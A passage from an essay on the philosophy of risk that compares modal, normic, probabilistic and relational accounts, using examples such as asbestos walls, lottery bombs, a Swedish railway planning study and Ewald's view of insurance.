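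The distinction is a good one, but Smith (2023) argues in *An objection to the modal account of risk* that it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a friend tells the woman to go ahead as long as there is no asbestos in any wall in the neighbourhood. The advice is sound but useless. Her own wall is one of these, so she can't reasonably believe that they are all clear unless she can reasonably believe that hers is. And if she can believe that, the other walls don't matter. "Go ahead as long as the modal risk is low" is just as useless, because following it means checking the close worlds, which include her own.

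Pritchard could accept this and say that modal risk is real even if it can't guide her, just as half-lives are real even though physicists didn't introduce the concept to help people make decisions. But he would then have to explain why anyone should care about modal risk, and Yang (2019) argues that its supporters have given no reason to.

### Are all truths maximally risky?

Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts that whatever happens was at maximal risk of happening, and argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. If somebody shoots me, I was not safe from being shot, however good my reasons for feeling safe. If being safe from something means there is no real risk of it, then everything bad that happens must have been a risk.

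Grossi's second argument uses claims about what would happen. If a bad jumper would fall into the stream if he jumped, and he does jump, then there is a high risk that he will fall in, even if he thinks he is an excellent jumper. More generally:

If B would be true if A were true, and A is true, then there is a high risk of B.

But any truth would be true if it were true. So if we substitute the same truth for both A and B, it follows that there is a high risk of every truth. He then uses a further principle, that two claims have the same risk if each would be true if the other were, to conclude that this risk is maximal.

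Grossi argues that there is a high risk of whatever would follow from a truth. In his example, John has lived for over a month in a house with enough nuclear waste under the garden to kill anyone who stays there that long. John is clearly at high risk of dying from radiation, and Grossi asks how the risk of the waste being there could be low when the risk of John dying from it is high.

One answer is that we hold different facts fixed in the two statements. When we say that John is at high risk of dying, we take the presence of the waste as given. When we ask how great the risk is that there is waste in a garden, we leave its presence open, and if only one garden in a million contains any, it is natural to call the risk low. The asbestos case has the same structure. The modal account is right that asbestos in a wall is a hazard regardless of anyone's evidence, but it also treats the presence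 of the hazard as a maximal risk.

The step from "not safe" to "high risk" in the argument from safety is also too quick. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and Yen has mortgaged her house to buy all but one. Triss has the last ticket and wins. Yen was not safe from losing, but most of us would say that she was extraordinarily unlucky because the risk was so low. For Grossi the risk was maximal, and he thinks we resist this because we confuse modal risk with probability. His view is harder to accept alongside the modal account of luck, on which an event is lucky if it happens but fails to happen in a wide range of close worlds. Hirvelä points out in *Metaphysics of risk and luck* that the two modal accounts together allow the same thing to be both maximally lucky and maximally risky, and he thinks nothing can be both.

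### Does risk vary with perspective?

The question of whether a risk is the same for everybody underlies the dispute about the wall. Smith considers two people who have bet on heads. The coin has landed heads, but only the second person has seen it. The first says there is a high risk that it landed tails, while the second says there is none. If a risk belonged to the event alone, at most one of them could be right. It can't be the first, because the second knows more. But if we side with the second for that reason, the best judge of any risk will be someone who knows the outcome, and every risk will be either maximal or zero.

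Smith concludes that risk is a relation between a possible event and a body of evidence, so both bettors are right relative to their own evidence. This fits with evidential probability, which explained the asteroid figures. On this view, risk depends on a person's evidence but not on her opinion, because she can misjudge what her evidence supports.

Smith then supposes that, unknown to both bettors, the coin has heads on both sides. The first bettor now seems, in a sense, to have been wrong to say there was a high risk of tails. Smith calls this a "semi-objective" reading, on which we assess the risk relative to the speaker's evidence and certain important facts that she may not know. Hansson's remark about the grass snake makes sense in the same way. The walker's evidence leaves open the possibility that the snake will poison her, but adding the facts about grass snake anatomy rules it out.

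It is hard to say which facts to add. Smith insists that when we ask about the risk of asbestos, we must never add its presence or absence, because that would bring back the modal account's problem. But when a coin has two heads, he does add a fact that settles the outcome, since the coin can't land tails. The contents of a wall are as fixed as the faces of a coin, and so are many hidden properties of an untested AI system, so it wouldn't help him to say that the faces are a fixed feature of the set-up. Perhaps the choice depends on what we want to know. Someone deciding whether to drill needs to leave the wall's contents open, but an inspector explaining why the last owner fell ill doesn't.

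### Risk as what would need no explanation

Ebert and colleagues propose another account, based on a notion of normality that Smith developed earlier. If the lights in a house start to flicker, "that's not normal" means that flickering is rare and that there must be some explanation for it, such as a fault in the wiring. By contrast, any six lottery numbers are very unlikely to come up, but no special explanation is needed if they do, because some six numbers had to. On this "normic" account, an event is riskier the less abnormal it would be, given the evidence.

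This account agrees with Pritchard about his two bombs, since the horse's victory would need a lot of explanation and the lottery result none. It also avoids the asbestos objection, because abnormal things do happen. Suppose a surveyor has tested the wall and found no asbestos. If there is some after all, there must be an explanation, such as a mix-up at the laboratory. The risk is therefore low on the woman's evidence, even if the asbestos is there. O'Sullivan and Mace stress that a given body of evidence settles whether an event would call for explanation, whether or not anybody wants one.

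The normic account gets some support from the law. Hirvelä and Paterson describe a pedestrian injured by a bus that nobody identified, on a street where the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses. In a second case, the companies have equal shares of the traffic, but the pedestrian testifies that a Blue Bus hit her, and such testimony is 75% reliable. The probability that the company is responsible is the same in both cases, yet many people think a court could hold it liable only in the second. On the normic account, this is because false testimony would need an explanation, while nothing would need explaining if the bus had been one of the other 25%. But courts may have other reasons to be wary of market shares. If they relied on them, a company with 75% of the buses would have to pay for every accident in which nobody identified the bus.

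Critics doubt that the need for explanation is a good measure of normality. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* notes that when a situation is already abnormal, further abnormal events may need no special explanation. Hirvelä and Paterson use the example of dry spaghetti, which almost always breaks into three or more pieces when bent from both ends. This reputedly puzzled Richard Feynman. Someone who has broken dozens of strands knows that the next will do the same, so the risk of that is high. But Hirvelä and Paterson think the break still calls for an explanation, in which case the normic account makes the risk low. Smith's supporters can answer that we need to explain why spaghetti in general breaks like this, not why the next strand does. After dozens of such breaks, a strand that broke neatly in two would need a special explanation.

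### Whether small risks add up

The normic and probabilistic accounts disagree most sharply about what Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning. Suppose you can be late for a meeting only if your car breaks down or you get stuck in traffic. The car is new and the roads are quiet, so there is a low risk of each, and you conclude that there is a low risk of being late. The pattern is:

The risk of P is low. The risk of Q is low. Therefore the risk of P or Q is low.

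This is valid on the normic account, because every way of being late involves a breakdown or a traffic jam, so being late would need at least as much explanation as the more normal of the two. It is also valid on the modal account, because in the closest world where you are late, the car must break down or you must get stuck in traffic.

If risk is probability, the pattern is invalid. To convict someone of theft, a court in many countries must be satisfied that the defendant took the property, that the owner had not agreed, and that the defendant meant to keep it. Courts apply the standard of proof to each point separately. If there is a 5% probability of error on each, and the errors are independent, the probability that the defendant is innocent is

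1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

So a court could be 95% sure of every element of the crime and only 86% sure that the defendant committed it. Regulators who ignore any risk below a threshold face a similar problem, since the risks they ignore may add up to well above it.

Ebert and colleagues regard these practices as a reason to look beyond probability, though they accept the practices may need reform. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith has since built the normic account into a theory of rational choice to identify risks small enough to ignore. Hirvelä and Paterson think regulators ignore small risks only to save effort. They also point out that on the normic account as first stated, the pattern holds for risks of any size. If you lose one bet when a die lands on six and another when it lands on five or six, you are more likely to lose the second, but the two risks are equal on this account.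 When someone tosses a coin, heads, tails, and "heads or tails" are even equally and maximally risky, because each would be perfectly normal.

Smith's reply in 2026 extends the scale. Imagine possible worlds in nested groups, starting with the most normal and adding less normal ones at each step. He now measures the risk of an event as

the number of groups in which it happens in every world − the number of groups in which it happens in none.

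Zero is the midpoint of this scale. If you wake up with the curtains drawn and no idea of the weather, the risk of rain is zero, because it rains in some of the most normal worlds and not in others. If you then hear drops on the window, the risk rises above zero, because a dry day would now need an explanation. When a coin is tossed, the risks of heads and of tails are both zero, while the risk of "heads or tails" is at the maximum. High risks can also add up. If the fuel gauge is near empty and a tyre seems to have a slow leak, a trip without problems would need two explanations instead of one.

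But the normic risk of the die landing on five is still zero, as is the risk of it landing on six and the risk of it landing on five or six. Smith accepts this. He thinks it is obvious that probabilities add up, but not obvious that every legitimate kind of risk must.

The drawback becomes clearer if we add a fourth bomb, which explodes if a tossed coin lands heads. Its risk on the new scale is zero, the midpoint, as is the risk of both lottery bombs. Smith compares the midpoint to a probability of 0.5, and says that even a middling risk of a bomb going off should count as very high. That is certainly true of the coin bomb, but someone who could swap it for a bomb set off by a billion-to-one lottery should do so at once, and the normic account gives her no reason to.

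### Combining closeness and proportion

Hirvelä and Paterson try to keep what is right in both approaches with a "unified theory". On their view, the risk of an event depends on the proportion of possible worlds in which it happens and on how similar those worlds are to ours. They give each world a similarity score of up to 1, the score of the actual world, and calculate

risk = (sum of the scores of the worlds where it happens) / (sum of the scores of all the worlds).

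One of their examples has five worlds with similarity scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. If a bomb explodes only in the two least similar worlds, the risk is (0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.2. If it explodes only in the two worlds that score 0.7, the risk is 1.4/3, or about 0.47. An account based on proportions alone would give 0.4 in both cases, because the bomb explodes in two of the five worlds each time.

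A possibility's being true no longer makes its risk maximal. If the actual world is the only one of the five in which the wall contains asbestos, the risk is 1/3. Small risks add up, and the bomb with the billion-to-one lottery is less risky than the first. Pritchard's second bomb is less risky than his first as long as neither actually explodes. If the unlikely events involving the horse, the team and the Queen are actually about to happen, the second bomb can be the riskier one, which Hirvelä and Paterson don't see as a problem.

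Smith objects that these scores obey all the mathematical laws of probability, so the theory faces the same objections as the probabilistic account. In a fair lottery with fourteen million possible results, the results are equally risky and their risks must add up to 1, so each has a risk of one in fourteen million, as before. A large enough lottery would therefore make the first bomb less risky than the second, but Pritchard held that a bomb set off by a lottery is riskier than one set off by three bizarre coincidences, however large the lottery. Smith concludes that anyone convinced by the bomb and revolver examples should reject the unified theory, and that anyone else has no reason to give up ordinary probability.

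Hirvelä and Paterson anticipated part of this. They say that their theory goes beyond the laws of probability by requiring closer worlds to count for more. But Grossi points out that the actual world then always gets the most weight, so the number on which a fair die will in fact land is slightly riskier than the others. Nobody could use this difference when placing a bet. It is also unclear how to measure whether a world deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.5, and without a method the calculation is more precise than its inputs.

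### Several kinds of risk

Ebert and colleagues suspect that there is no single correct account of risk, and that our ordinary idea of it contains both a probabilistic and a normic notion. If so, the one-third of their respondents who thought the lottery bomb riskier may have been judging normic risk correctly rather than misjudging probability. Hirvelä and Paterson object that we would then need to know which notion to use in a given case, and how to calculate the risk of a complex event when we know the normic risk of one part and the probability of another.

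O'Sullivan and Mace address the first problem by asking what people need the idea of risk for. They answer that it helps us make decisions that reduce harm when we don't know what will happen. In the basic case, one person makes one decision, such as whether to run a marathon. About one runner in 100,000 dies of cardiac arrest, but the figure varies with age, sex and medical history, and she may have no way to find the one that applies to her. She can much more easily tell that her death would need a special explanation if she has no symptoms and no family history of heart disease. O'Sullivan and Mace therefore place normic risk at the core of the concept.

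The city council that organises the marathon has a different need. If each runner's death would be abnormal, the normic risk that somebody will die is low as well. But with 10,000 runners, the probability of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly one in ten. The council should clearly go by this figure when deciding whether to buy defibrillators.

The argument about the council is convincing, but it weakens the argument about the runner, because a runner who knows the council's figure can divide it by the number of runners to get a rough figure for herself. O'Sullivan and Mace also consider a runner who has a 50% chance of having a heart condition inherited from a parent. They say she should regard the risk as reasonably high, because her death would not be particularly abnormal. But they estimate that even runners who have the condition have only about a 0.05%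 chance of dying in the race. That is 50 times the average and may be a good reason to see a doctor, but the reason seems to come from the numbers rather than from how abnormal her death would be.

O'Sullivan and Mace reserve modal risk for peripheral cases, where nobody's evidence matters. Their example is an asteroid heading for Earth that no one has detected or has any reason to expect. An impact is neither probable nor normal on anyone's evidence, but in one sense we are at high risk. People with the same evidence can also be in different situations. Suppose two neighbours with the same evidence are each about to drill into a wall, and only one of the walls contains asbestos. Both should take the same precautions, and O'Sullivan and Mace find it intuitive that both have the same risk of finding asbestos. Yet only one of them can release any fibres, and this would be true even if neither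 had ever heard of asbestos.

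## A railway plan: risk as a relation between a threat and something valued

Asbestos fibres can cause cancer in a person's lungs, but they don't harm bricks. So it seems incomplete to call asbestos a risk without saying what it is a risk to. In *A relational theory of risk*, Boholm and Corvellec (2011) define risk as requiring a risk object, which poses the threat, an object at risk, which somebody values, and a relationship between them, in which people believe the first could cause harm to the second under certain circumstances. For a woman about to drill into a wall that contains asbestos, the risk object is the asbestos, the object at risk is her health, and the relationship is the account of how drilling releases fibres that she then breathes in.

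The theory develops an idea of the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who argued in 1992 that every risk includes an object, a possible harm and an alleged causal link between them. Almost anything can be a risk object, such as lightning or a new law, or be at risk, such as a principle or a company. The same thing can also be both. A dog is a threat to the postman, but its owner may worry that a car will hit it.

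### What the planners wrote down

In *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, Boholm and Corvellec (2015) apply the theory to a railway in western Sweden. In 2004 the government decided to double the track north of Gothenburg for high-speed trains, and the new line opened in December 2012. Between March 2007 and the autumn of 2008, Boholm, an anthropologist, attended all 23 planning meetings for a rural stretch near the city of Trollhättan. She took notes, talked to the planners, and collected minutes, reports and handbooks.

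At a one-day meeting in March 2007, about fifteen officials and consultants wrote every risk they could think of on sticky notes. They then had to state what each risk would affect: time, money, the quality of the result, the environment, working conditions, trust among partners, or third parties. When somebody asked about risks that the Rail Administration couldn't influence, such as heavy rain, an official told the group to concentrate on what planning could influence. The resulting list had 125 risks, and by May the plan contained 86.

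The Rail Administration defined the size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its consequence. The planners scored each from 1 to 5, so the highest possible result was 25. These are some of the scores from the March meeting:

| Risk | Probability | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad planning or lack of competence | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Too few contractors, leading to high prices | 3 | 5 | 15 |
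| Loss of trust in the Rail Administration | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| An incompetent contractor | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Discovery of a new species of bird or plant | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Finding a new species would delight a botanist, but the planners listed it as a risk because conservation law might then delay the railway. They listed a sensational archaeological discovery for a similar reason. An archaeologist would instead see the remains as the object at risk and the railway as the threat.

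People can also agree about the threat but worry about different things. *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk* (von Scheve and Lange, 2023) extends the relational theory to cases where several people refer to the same risk object but each has a different object at risk. The planners discussed a landslide into a local river, which could cause an ecological disaster. They also feared that the public would blame the Rail Administration for the landslide, even if it had natural causes.

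The planners' values also influenced the scores. They thought it would not matter much if the signals, power supply and track failed to work together properly, unless this happened on the day of the inauguration. The fault would be the same on any other day, but fewer important people would see it.

Boholm and Corvellec conclude that people identify risks from the "inside-out", starting with what they value and looking for things that could threaten it. The study shows that we can't explain why a rare bird and a shortage of contractors are on the same list unless we know that the planners cared about their schedule and budget. It is weaker evidence that the planners started with those values. They wrote down the risks and only then stated what each would affect, and the official procedure made them state this whether or not they had already been thinking about it. Their values may well have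 guided them from the start, but Boholm could observe only what they said and wrote.

She also observed only one stretch of one railway, and the two people who interpreted her notes had devised the theory. More basically, someone who attends meetings can record only the threats that somebody mentions. If the planners had overlooked a layer of unstable clay under the track, it would be missing from her notes as well as from their plan. So the study can help explain how a risk gets into a plan, but it can't show that the clay posed no risk.

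### A threat nobody has noticed

Whether there was such a risk depends on what kind of relation a risk is. It may be like being poisonous. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but harmless to people in ordinary amounts, so we have to say which creature we mean. But it was poisonous to dogs before anyone found out. If risk is a relation of this kind, the clay is a risk to the passengers if it could give way under their train, whether or not the planners discover this.

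Boholm and Corvellec distinguish the view that risk is independent of observers from the view that it depends on an observer, and they choose the second. On their view, a relationship of risk arises when people interpret one thing as a threat to another, so the clay is not yet a risk to the railway if nobody sees it as a threat.

We can test both readings on the builders who sawed asbestos boards before anyone knew that the dust caused cancer. On the first reading, they were at risk from the day they started work. On the second, there was no relationship of risk until somebody linked the dust to the disease. Boholm and Corvellec could reply that we now make this link in hindsight, and can therefore say that the builders were at risk. That works for asbestos, but not for a substance that kills people without anyone ever finding out. The theory implies that such a substance was never a risk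 to the people it killed. One could call it a danger instead, but then it is hard to say what toxicologists look for when they search for unknown risks.

Boholm herself has written in favour of the first reading. In a 2002 chapter quoted in Persson's *Objektiva risker?* (2003), she and Celio Ferreira write that the asbestos risk to builders can be said to have existed long before anyone identified it, and that this realist position gives legitimacy to institutions whose job is to discover risks.

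The later theory is not entirely consistent with the second reading either. Boholm and Corvellec write that to establish a relationship of risk, one must show that the risk object "actually has a potential to threaten" the object at risk. If the threat must be real, villagers who mistake a grass snake for a viper don't create a risk of poisoning, so interpretation isn't enough. The builders' case suggests that interpretation isn't necessary.

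Persson defends a version of the first reading. He thinks risk objects are things in the world with dispositions to affect us, and that one object can stand in different relations to different people. This would explain why we can discover risks and be mistaken about them. He also thinks it explains how a risk can change and remain the same risk. When he tucks his trousers into his socks to keep out ticks, his risk of Lyme disease falls, but it is still the risk he had before. A probability of 0.6 can't become one of 0.5, because they are different numbers. This is a good reason to think that something other than the number persists, although it might be the type of event, catching Lyme disease, rather than an object such as the tick.

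People can also know about a threat for centuries without treating it as a risk. Persson cites the historian Birgitta Odén, who found that people in older societies accepted the deaths of newborns as a natural loss but regarded a mother's death in childbirth as a risk and sought protection against it. It seems that the newborns were also at great risk, but that people saw no way to reduce it or were less willing to try. The second reading, however, may imply that the newborns were not at risk.

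The first reading has its own difficulties when nobody has noticed the object at risk. Suppose the railway's builders are about to drain a bog that contains the only specimens of an unknown plant. Nobody values the plant, because nobody knows it exists. If an object at risk must be something that somebody values, the plant is not at risk until a botanist finds it. This is odd, because the plant was just as close to extinction the day before.

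One solution is that people value rare plants in general, including those they haven't discovered. Another is that an object at risk only has to be something that can be harmed, whether or not anyone values it. The second is more plausible for a baby, because asbestos is bad for her lungs even though she has no opinion about them. But it makes risk depend on facts about what is good or bad for something, and many people doubt that evaluations can be facts.

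### Describing and evaluating at once

The relational theory explains why Hansson's tourist and farmer don't contradict each other, though they seem to support this doubt by calling the same rain a risk and a chance. The tourist is talking about his holiday and the farmer about his crops, and the rain can be a risk to the holiday without being a risk to the crops.

Each of them can also be wrong about the risk. If the drought has baked the soil hard, water from a cloudburst may run off the surface and carry the seedlings away. The farmer would then be wrong to think the rain was no risk to his crops, however much he wanted it. People's wants can explain why they ask about holidays or crops, but not how the rain will affect either.

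The philosopher Niklas Möller argues that risk is what moral philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time, as cruelty and bravery do. Someone who calls a soldier brave praises her and also implies that she faced danger, whereas someone who calls an action good approves of it but tells us little about what it was like. Similarly, to call something a risk is to say that it might lead to harm, which normally counts against it.

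A risk analyst might hope to describe a risk and leave its evaluation to politicians. This separation is possible with body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors generally regard a result above 25 as unhealthy, but anyone can do the calculation without sharing that opinion.

Möller doubts that we can treat risk in the same way, because analysts have to make value judgments before they can say how large a risk is. For instance, they have to decide how much worse a death is than a broken leg. He also considers roadside cable barriers, which save many drivers but are especially dangerous to motorcyclists. The barriers may reduce the total expected harm, but it isn't obvious that they make the road safer. And if some car crashes are suicides, anyone comparing the safety of driving and flying has to decide whether to include them.

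The barriers and the suicides are fairly weak evidence for his view, because we can report the risk to drivers and to motorcyclists separately, and give crash rates with and without suicides. In the same way, a patient can have a different figure for each reference class. Comparing a broken leg with a death is a better example, because no further measurement could settle how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

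Philosophers such as John McDowell hold that we can't understand a thick concept without understanding its evaluative point. A rare bird, a shortage of contractors and a loss of public trust share no physical property that would explain why they are all on the railway planners' list. Someone who didn't know what the planners cared about wouldn't know what they might add next. But understanding their values doesn't require sharing them. After 23 meetings, Boholm could presumably have extended the list herself, even if she didn't care when the railway opened. So an analyst can describe risks relative to other people's values without endorsing those values, although she can't leave values out.

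People can apply an evaluative concept correctly or incorrectly. Someone who called a soldier brave for walking towards guns she knew were unloaded would be mistaken. A planner who listed poisoning by grass snakes as a risk would be wrong about snakes, and one who listed "the contractors finish early and under budget" would probably be wrong about what is bad for the project.

Möller notes that McDowell and several other leading writers on thick concepts believe that evaluative judgments can be objectively true. Someone who thinks there are no facts about value can still accept that the planners could make mistakes, because whether discovering a new species would be bad for the schedule depends on the law and on how long an investigation takes. But she will deny that there is any fact about whether the schedule matters more than the species. The planners gave the discovery a 5 for its consequences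 for their project, and a conservationist could accept that score and still hope for the discovery.

### A couple under a boulder

Since the late 1990s, risk researchers have argued about how much of this belongs to the definition of risk. Eugene Rosa defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. His example was a couple beneath a boulder that may or may not fall from its ledge. On his definition, the couple's risk is a state of the world, whether or not they know about the boulder. Rosa regarded the uncertainty as a feature of the world too.

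Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, object that if risk is a state of the world, we can't call it high or low or compare the risks of different options. They instead define risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something humans value. Merkelsen (2011), in *The Expert-lay Controversy in Risk Research and Management*, describes the exchange that followed. Rosa replied that Aven and Renn had confused what exists with what people know, and that terms like "severity" introduced a subjective element. They answered that "uncertainty must be someone's uncertainty", so risk can't be a matter of the world alone.

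Their objection about high and low risks is not decisive. Storms are events, and we call some stronger than others. Rosa could likewise say that the couple's situation is riskier the more loosely the boulder is attached.

Determinism is a more serious problem for Rosa. In a 1998 passage quoted by Persson, he says that the term "risk" has no meaning if the future is predetermined, or independent of what people do now. But the cracks in the rock and tomorrow's weather may already determine whether the boulder will fall. In that case there is no risk on Rosa's view, even if the boulder is about to kill the couple. His definition was meant to make risk a plain fact about their situation, but it works only if the future is open, which is much more plausible for a radioactive atom than for a boulder.

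Unnoticed threats are a problem for Aven and Renn's view. Suppose the couple are sure they are safe, and nobody else knows about the boulder. If uncertainty must belong to someone, it isn't clear whose uncertainty makes their situation risky. Aven has since argued that no one would dispute that future events are unknown, and that this doesn't depend on what a particular person knows. He concludes that the uncertainty exists objectively, in the sense that practically everyone would agree about it.

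*On the ontological status of the concept of risk*, a 2011 paper by Aven, Renn and Rosa, distinguishes risk itself from the models and probabilities that people use to describe it. Aven illustrates the distinction with divers in the offshore oil industry in the 1970s. An analyst at the time might have estimated a 1% probability that diving would damage a diver's health over the next thirty years. Many divers later developed severe health problems. On the 2011 paper's approach, the 1% was only a description of the risk, and it left out how little anyone understood about the effects of diving. It could not have left anything out if the risk had been the 1% itself.

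This is an improvement, because it allows people to face a risk that nobody has estimated. But universal agreement about something doesn't make it independent of minds. If it is already settled whether the boulder will fall, the outcome is unknown only in the sense that people don't know it. Risk managers have little reason to worry about this, since they always deal with people who don't know the future. It matters more for Rosa's original claim that risk would exist without observers.

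Merkelsen thinks both sides were wrong. Rosa had defended his view partly by arguing that "risk" and "danger" are synonyms, as dictionaries suggest, and that dangers are clearly real. Merkelsen tests this by comparing uses of the two words in the boulder example. Saying that the couple are exposed to a risk means the same as saying that they are exposed to a danger. But if they choose to sit there, we can say that they take a risk, not that they take a danger. He concludes that risk involves "probabilistic agency", meaning that somebody acts while reckoning with what will probably happen. The danger from the boulder may be objective, but risks are real only "within a subjective ontology". They depend on people who think in this way, somewhat as money depends on people who accept it.

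Merkelsen discusses a similar distinction that the sociologist Niklas Luhmann had drawn earlier. Luhmann calls a possible loss a risk for those whose decision might cause it and a danger for those who merely suffer the effects. If the owner of the cliff knows that the boulder is loose but leaves the path open, he takes a risk and the couple are in danger.

This describes an important difference between the owner and the couple, but the evidence from grammar doesn't show that risk requires an agent. The idea of a choice comes from the verb "take". In Merkelsen's first example, the couple are exposed to a risk without choosing anything, and Rescher's distinction between taking a risk and running one covers both cases. We can also say in English that the owner put the couple at risk. Merkelsen acknowledges that other languages may divide these words differently, which is another reason not to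 base a theory of what exists on English usage.

Still, someone could use the words as he recommends. *Risk, Danger, and Trust* (2018) proposes a "Relational Theory of Risk and Danger" because some threatening relationships are dangerous rather than risky. With a distinction like this, Boholm and Corvellec could reserve "risk" for threats that people have recognised and call the unnoticed clay under the railway a danger. The planners who left out the clay would then have missed a danger but made no mistake about the risks. This change in wording would not make the passengers any safer.

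## Insurance: the claim that there is no risk in reality

Fire is a danger to any house, but an insurer can't sell a policy against it without putting a price on it. Suppose a town has 1,000 similar houses, two of them burn down in an average year, and rebuilding one costs £200,000. The insurer can expect to pay out

2 × £200,000 = £400,000

a year, which is £400 per house. If every owner pays £400, plus something for the insurer's costs and profit, each of them exchanges a small probability of ruin for a modest bill.

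No owner could work out this price from her own house's history. If fires strike at random, she has a 90% chance of seeing none in 50 years (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90) and would wait 500 years for one on average. Finding the rate of two in a thousand requires counting fires across many houses.

Insuring one town isn't really enough, because in about one year in 19, five or more of the 1,000 houses will burn down, and the insurer will owe at least £1 million after collecting £400,000 for claims. If she insures 100,000 such houses, she can expect 200 fires a year, and a premium of £460 per house will cover up to 230, which is enough in more than 49 years out of 50. *The risk and its contractual coverage*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, explains that this technique relies on the losses being independent. One driver's accident generally doesn't make her neighbour's more likely, whereas a natural disaster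 affects many people at once.

The premium also depends on how the insurer groups the houses, so she can change what an owner pays even if the houses stay the same. Suppose 200 of the town's houses have thatched roofs, and on average one of the two yearly fires is in one of them. If she treats these houses as a separate group, their owners should each pay £200,000/200 = £1,000, and the other 800 owners only £250. If she puts everyone together, they all pay £400.

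### How an accident becomes a risk

The French philosopher François Ewald concluded from practices like these that "nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality." He added in the same essay, "Insurance and Risk" (1991), that anything can be a risk, depending on how one analyses the danger. Ewald was a student of Michel Foucault, who had studied how prisons, hospitals and other institutions govern people by classifying them, and Ewald studied insurance in the same spirit.

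The claim is less strange given Ewald's distinction between two uses of the word "risk", which *Reading ‘Insurance and Risk’* (Nagashima, 2017) explains. In everyday language, a risk is a danger or an unhappy event, and so "an objective threat". In insurance, it is "a specific mode of treatment" of events that can happen to a group of people. Nagashima gives the example of cancer. Someone who prepares for the financial loss treats cancer as a risk, while someone who leaves it to fate does not, though the second person is no less likely to get it.

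Ewald also compares insurers with judges. When a machine injures a worker, a judge assumes that the accident would not have happened unless somebody was at fault. An insurer only records that a certain number of accidents happen every year, regardless of who was careless. Before social insurance covered industrial accidents, injured workers had to sue their employers and prove them at fault, which Ewald describes as an unequal fight but also a fight for dignity. Afterwards, an expert looked up the injury in a table of payments (Nagashima, 2018).

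Ewald's argument is strongest if we apply it to the insurer's £400. This figure combines a probability with a loss, and no house carries a £400 risk until somebody has settled both. The probability belongs to a group whose boundaries the insurer chose. "Strictly speaking there is no such thing as an individual risk," Ewald writes in a passage that Nagashima discusses, because otherwise insurance would be no more than a bet. The loss is a sum of money that a contract fixes in advance. The insurer will pay to rebuild the house but can't replace the family photographs or bring back a father who died in the fire.

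Since people can do this for almost any misfortune, almost anything can become a risk. They insured ships first. Ewald (2019), in *The Values of Insurance*, explains that feudal economies did not need this kind of security because their property was tied to the land, and that the need arose when traders' capital began to circulate and faced new dangers. People later insured their houses, their harvests and eventually their own lives. In this sense, Ewald says, the insurer "produces risks" where people had previously resigned themselves to bad luck.

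Insurers can even transfer a priced risk separately from the house it concerns. If our insurer passes a quarter of her pool to a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) in Zurich, £100 of each £400 goes there. Ewald asks what this quantity, which insurers can divide as they like, has in common with the event that each person fears. One answer is that both depend on how often houses burn down. If the number of fires doubles, the reinsurer will have to pay twice as much.

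Ewald does not deny that there are such rates. He reports that in nineteenth-century mining statistics, large groups of workers in the same occupation had about the same number of accidents every year, and he says this constancy "strikingly manifests the objective nature of risk". He exaggerates when he adds that a mine or factory will have a consistent percentage of injuries whatever the size of its workforce, since a small factory's accidents will vary from year to year just as one town's fires do. But he probably would not have written any of this if he thought insurers made up the rates. In a later article, which the casebook *Insurance Law* quotes, he expressly limits himself to insurance, where risk is "nothing but the assessment of a value".

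The sociologist Mitchell Dean makes a broader claim in *Risk, calculable and incalculable*, a chapter in a book edited by Deborah Lupton. He begins with Ewald's sentence and describes risk as a set of ways of ordering reality so that people can calculate and govern it. Dean calls risk a category of our understanding, a term from Immanuel Kant, who thought that we organise experience with concepts such as cause and effect. Dean concludes that we can't speak of incalculable risks.

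This seems wrong as an account of what most people mean by "risk". Home insurance policies usually exclude damage from war, partly because insurers can't estimate it well and because a war can destroy many houses at once. On Dean's view, a family living near the front line might face no risk of losing their home to a shell, because nobody has found a way to calculate it. Dean could reply that the family is in danger rather than at risk, but that would only reserve the word "risk" for dangers that somebody has made calculable. It wouldn't show that the family's situation is any less real than it seems.

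### Three kinds of social construction

Möller, who argues that risk is a thick concept, also distinguishes three things people may mean when they call something a social construction.

| What depends on society | Möller's example | In the insured town |
|---|---|---|
| The thing's existence | Money | The policy and the £400 premium |
| Some of its features, which change when people classify it | Women, whose lives change with what others expect of them | The behaviour of owners who know how the insurer has classified their houses |
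| Only the concept | Quarks | The number of fires per thousand houses |

A coin is money only because people accept it as payment. If they all stopped, it would be just a metal disc. A premium likewise depends on people accepting contracts and a currency. Without these, nobody could owe £400 to insure a thatched roof, and no part of that sum could move to Zurich.

People's behaviour can also change in response to a classification. If the insurer offers a discount to owners who have their wiring checked, the number of fires may fall from two a year to one, and the premium from £400 to £200. Or owners who know she will pay for a new house may stop sweeping their chimneys. According to Behrent (2019), in *Introduction to François Ewald’s “The Values of Insurance”*, people once distrusted insurance because it encouraged reckless conduct, whereas Ewald later praised it for promoting personal responsibility.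 Either way, insurers partly create the rates they record, but they do so by changing what owners do. Secretly moving a house to another group would not make it more likely to burn down.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently introduced the concept of a quark in 1964. They needed centuries of physics and the institutions that supported it, but quarks had already existed for billions of years. The concept of an accident rate likewise depends on record-keeping and probability theory, but houses could burn down at a rate of two in a thousand a year before anyone compiled the figures.

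The insurance argument therefore supports the strongest kind of construction only for premiums, policies and the priced risks that insurers trade. For fire rates, it supports the second kind when insurance changes how people behave, and otherwise only the third. The claim that everyday risk does not exist in reality requires the strongest kind for everything, including the fires.

Möller adds that even this would not make risk unreal or subjective. Money is real, and anyone who thinks she has £1,000 in her account when she has £10 will find out she is wrong when she tries to spend more than £10. Ewald could reply that "in reality" means "in nature, apart from what people do". He would then be right about the premium, but he would also have to say that there is no money in reality.

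### Which dangers people pick out

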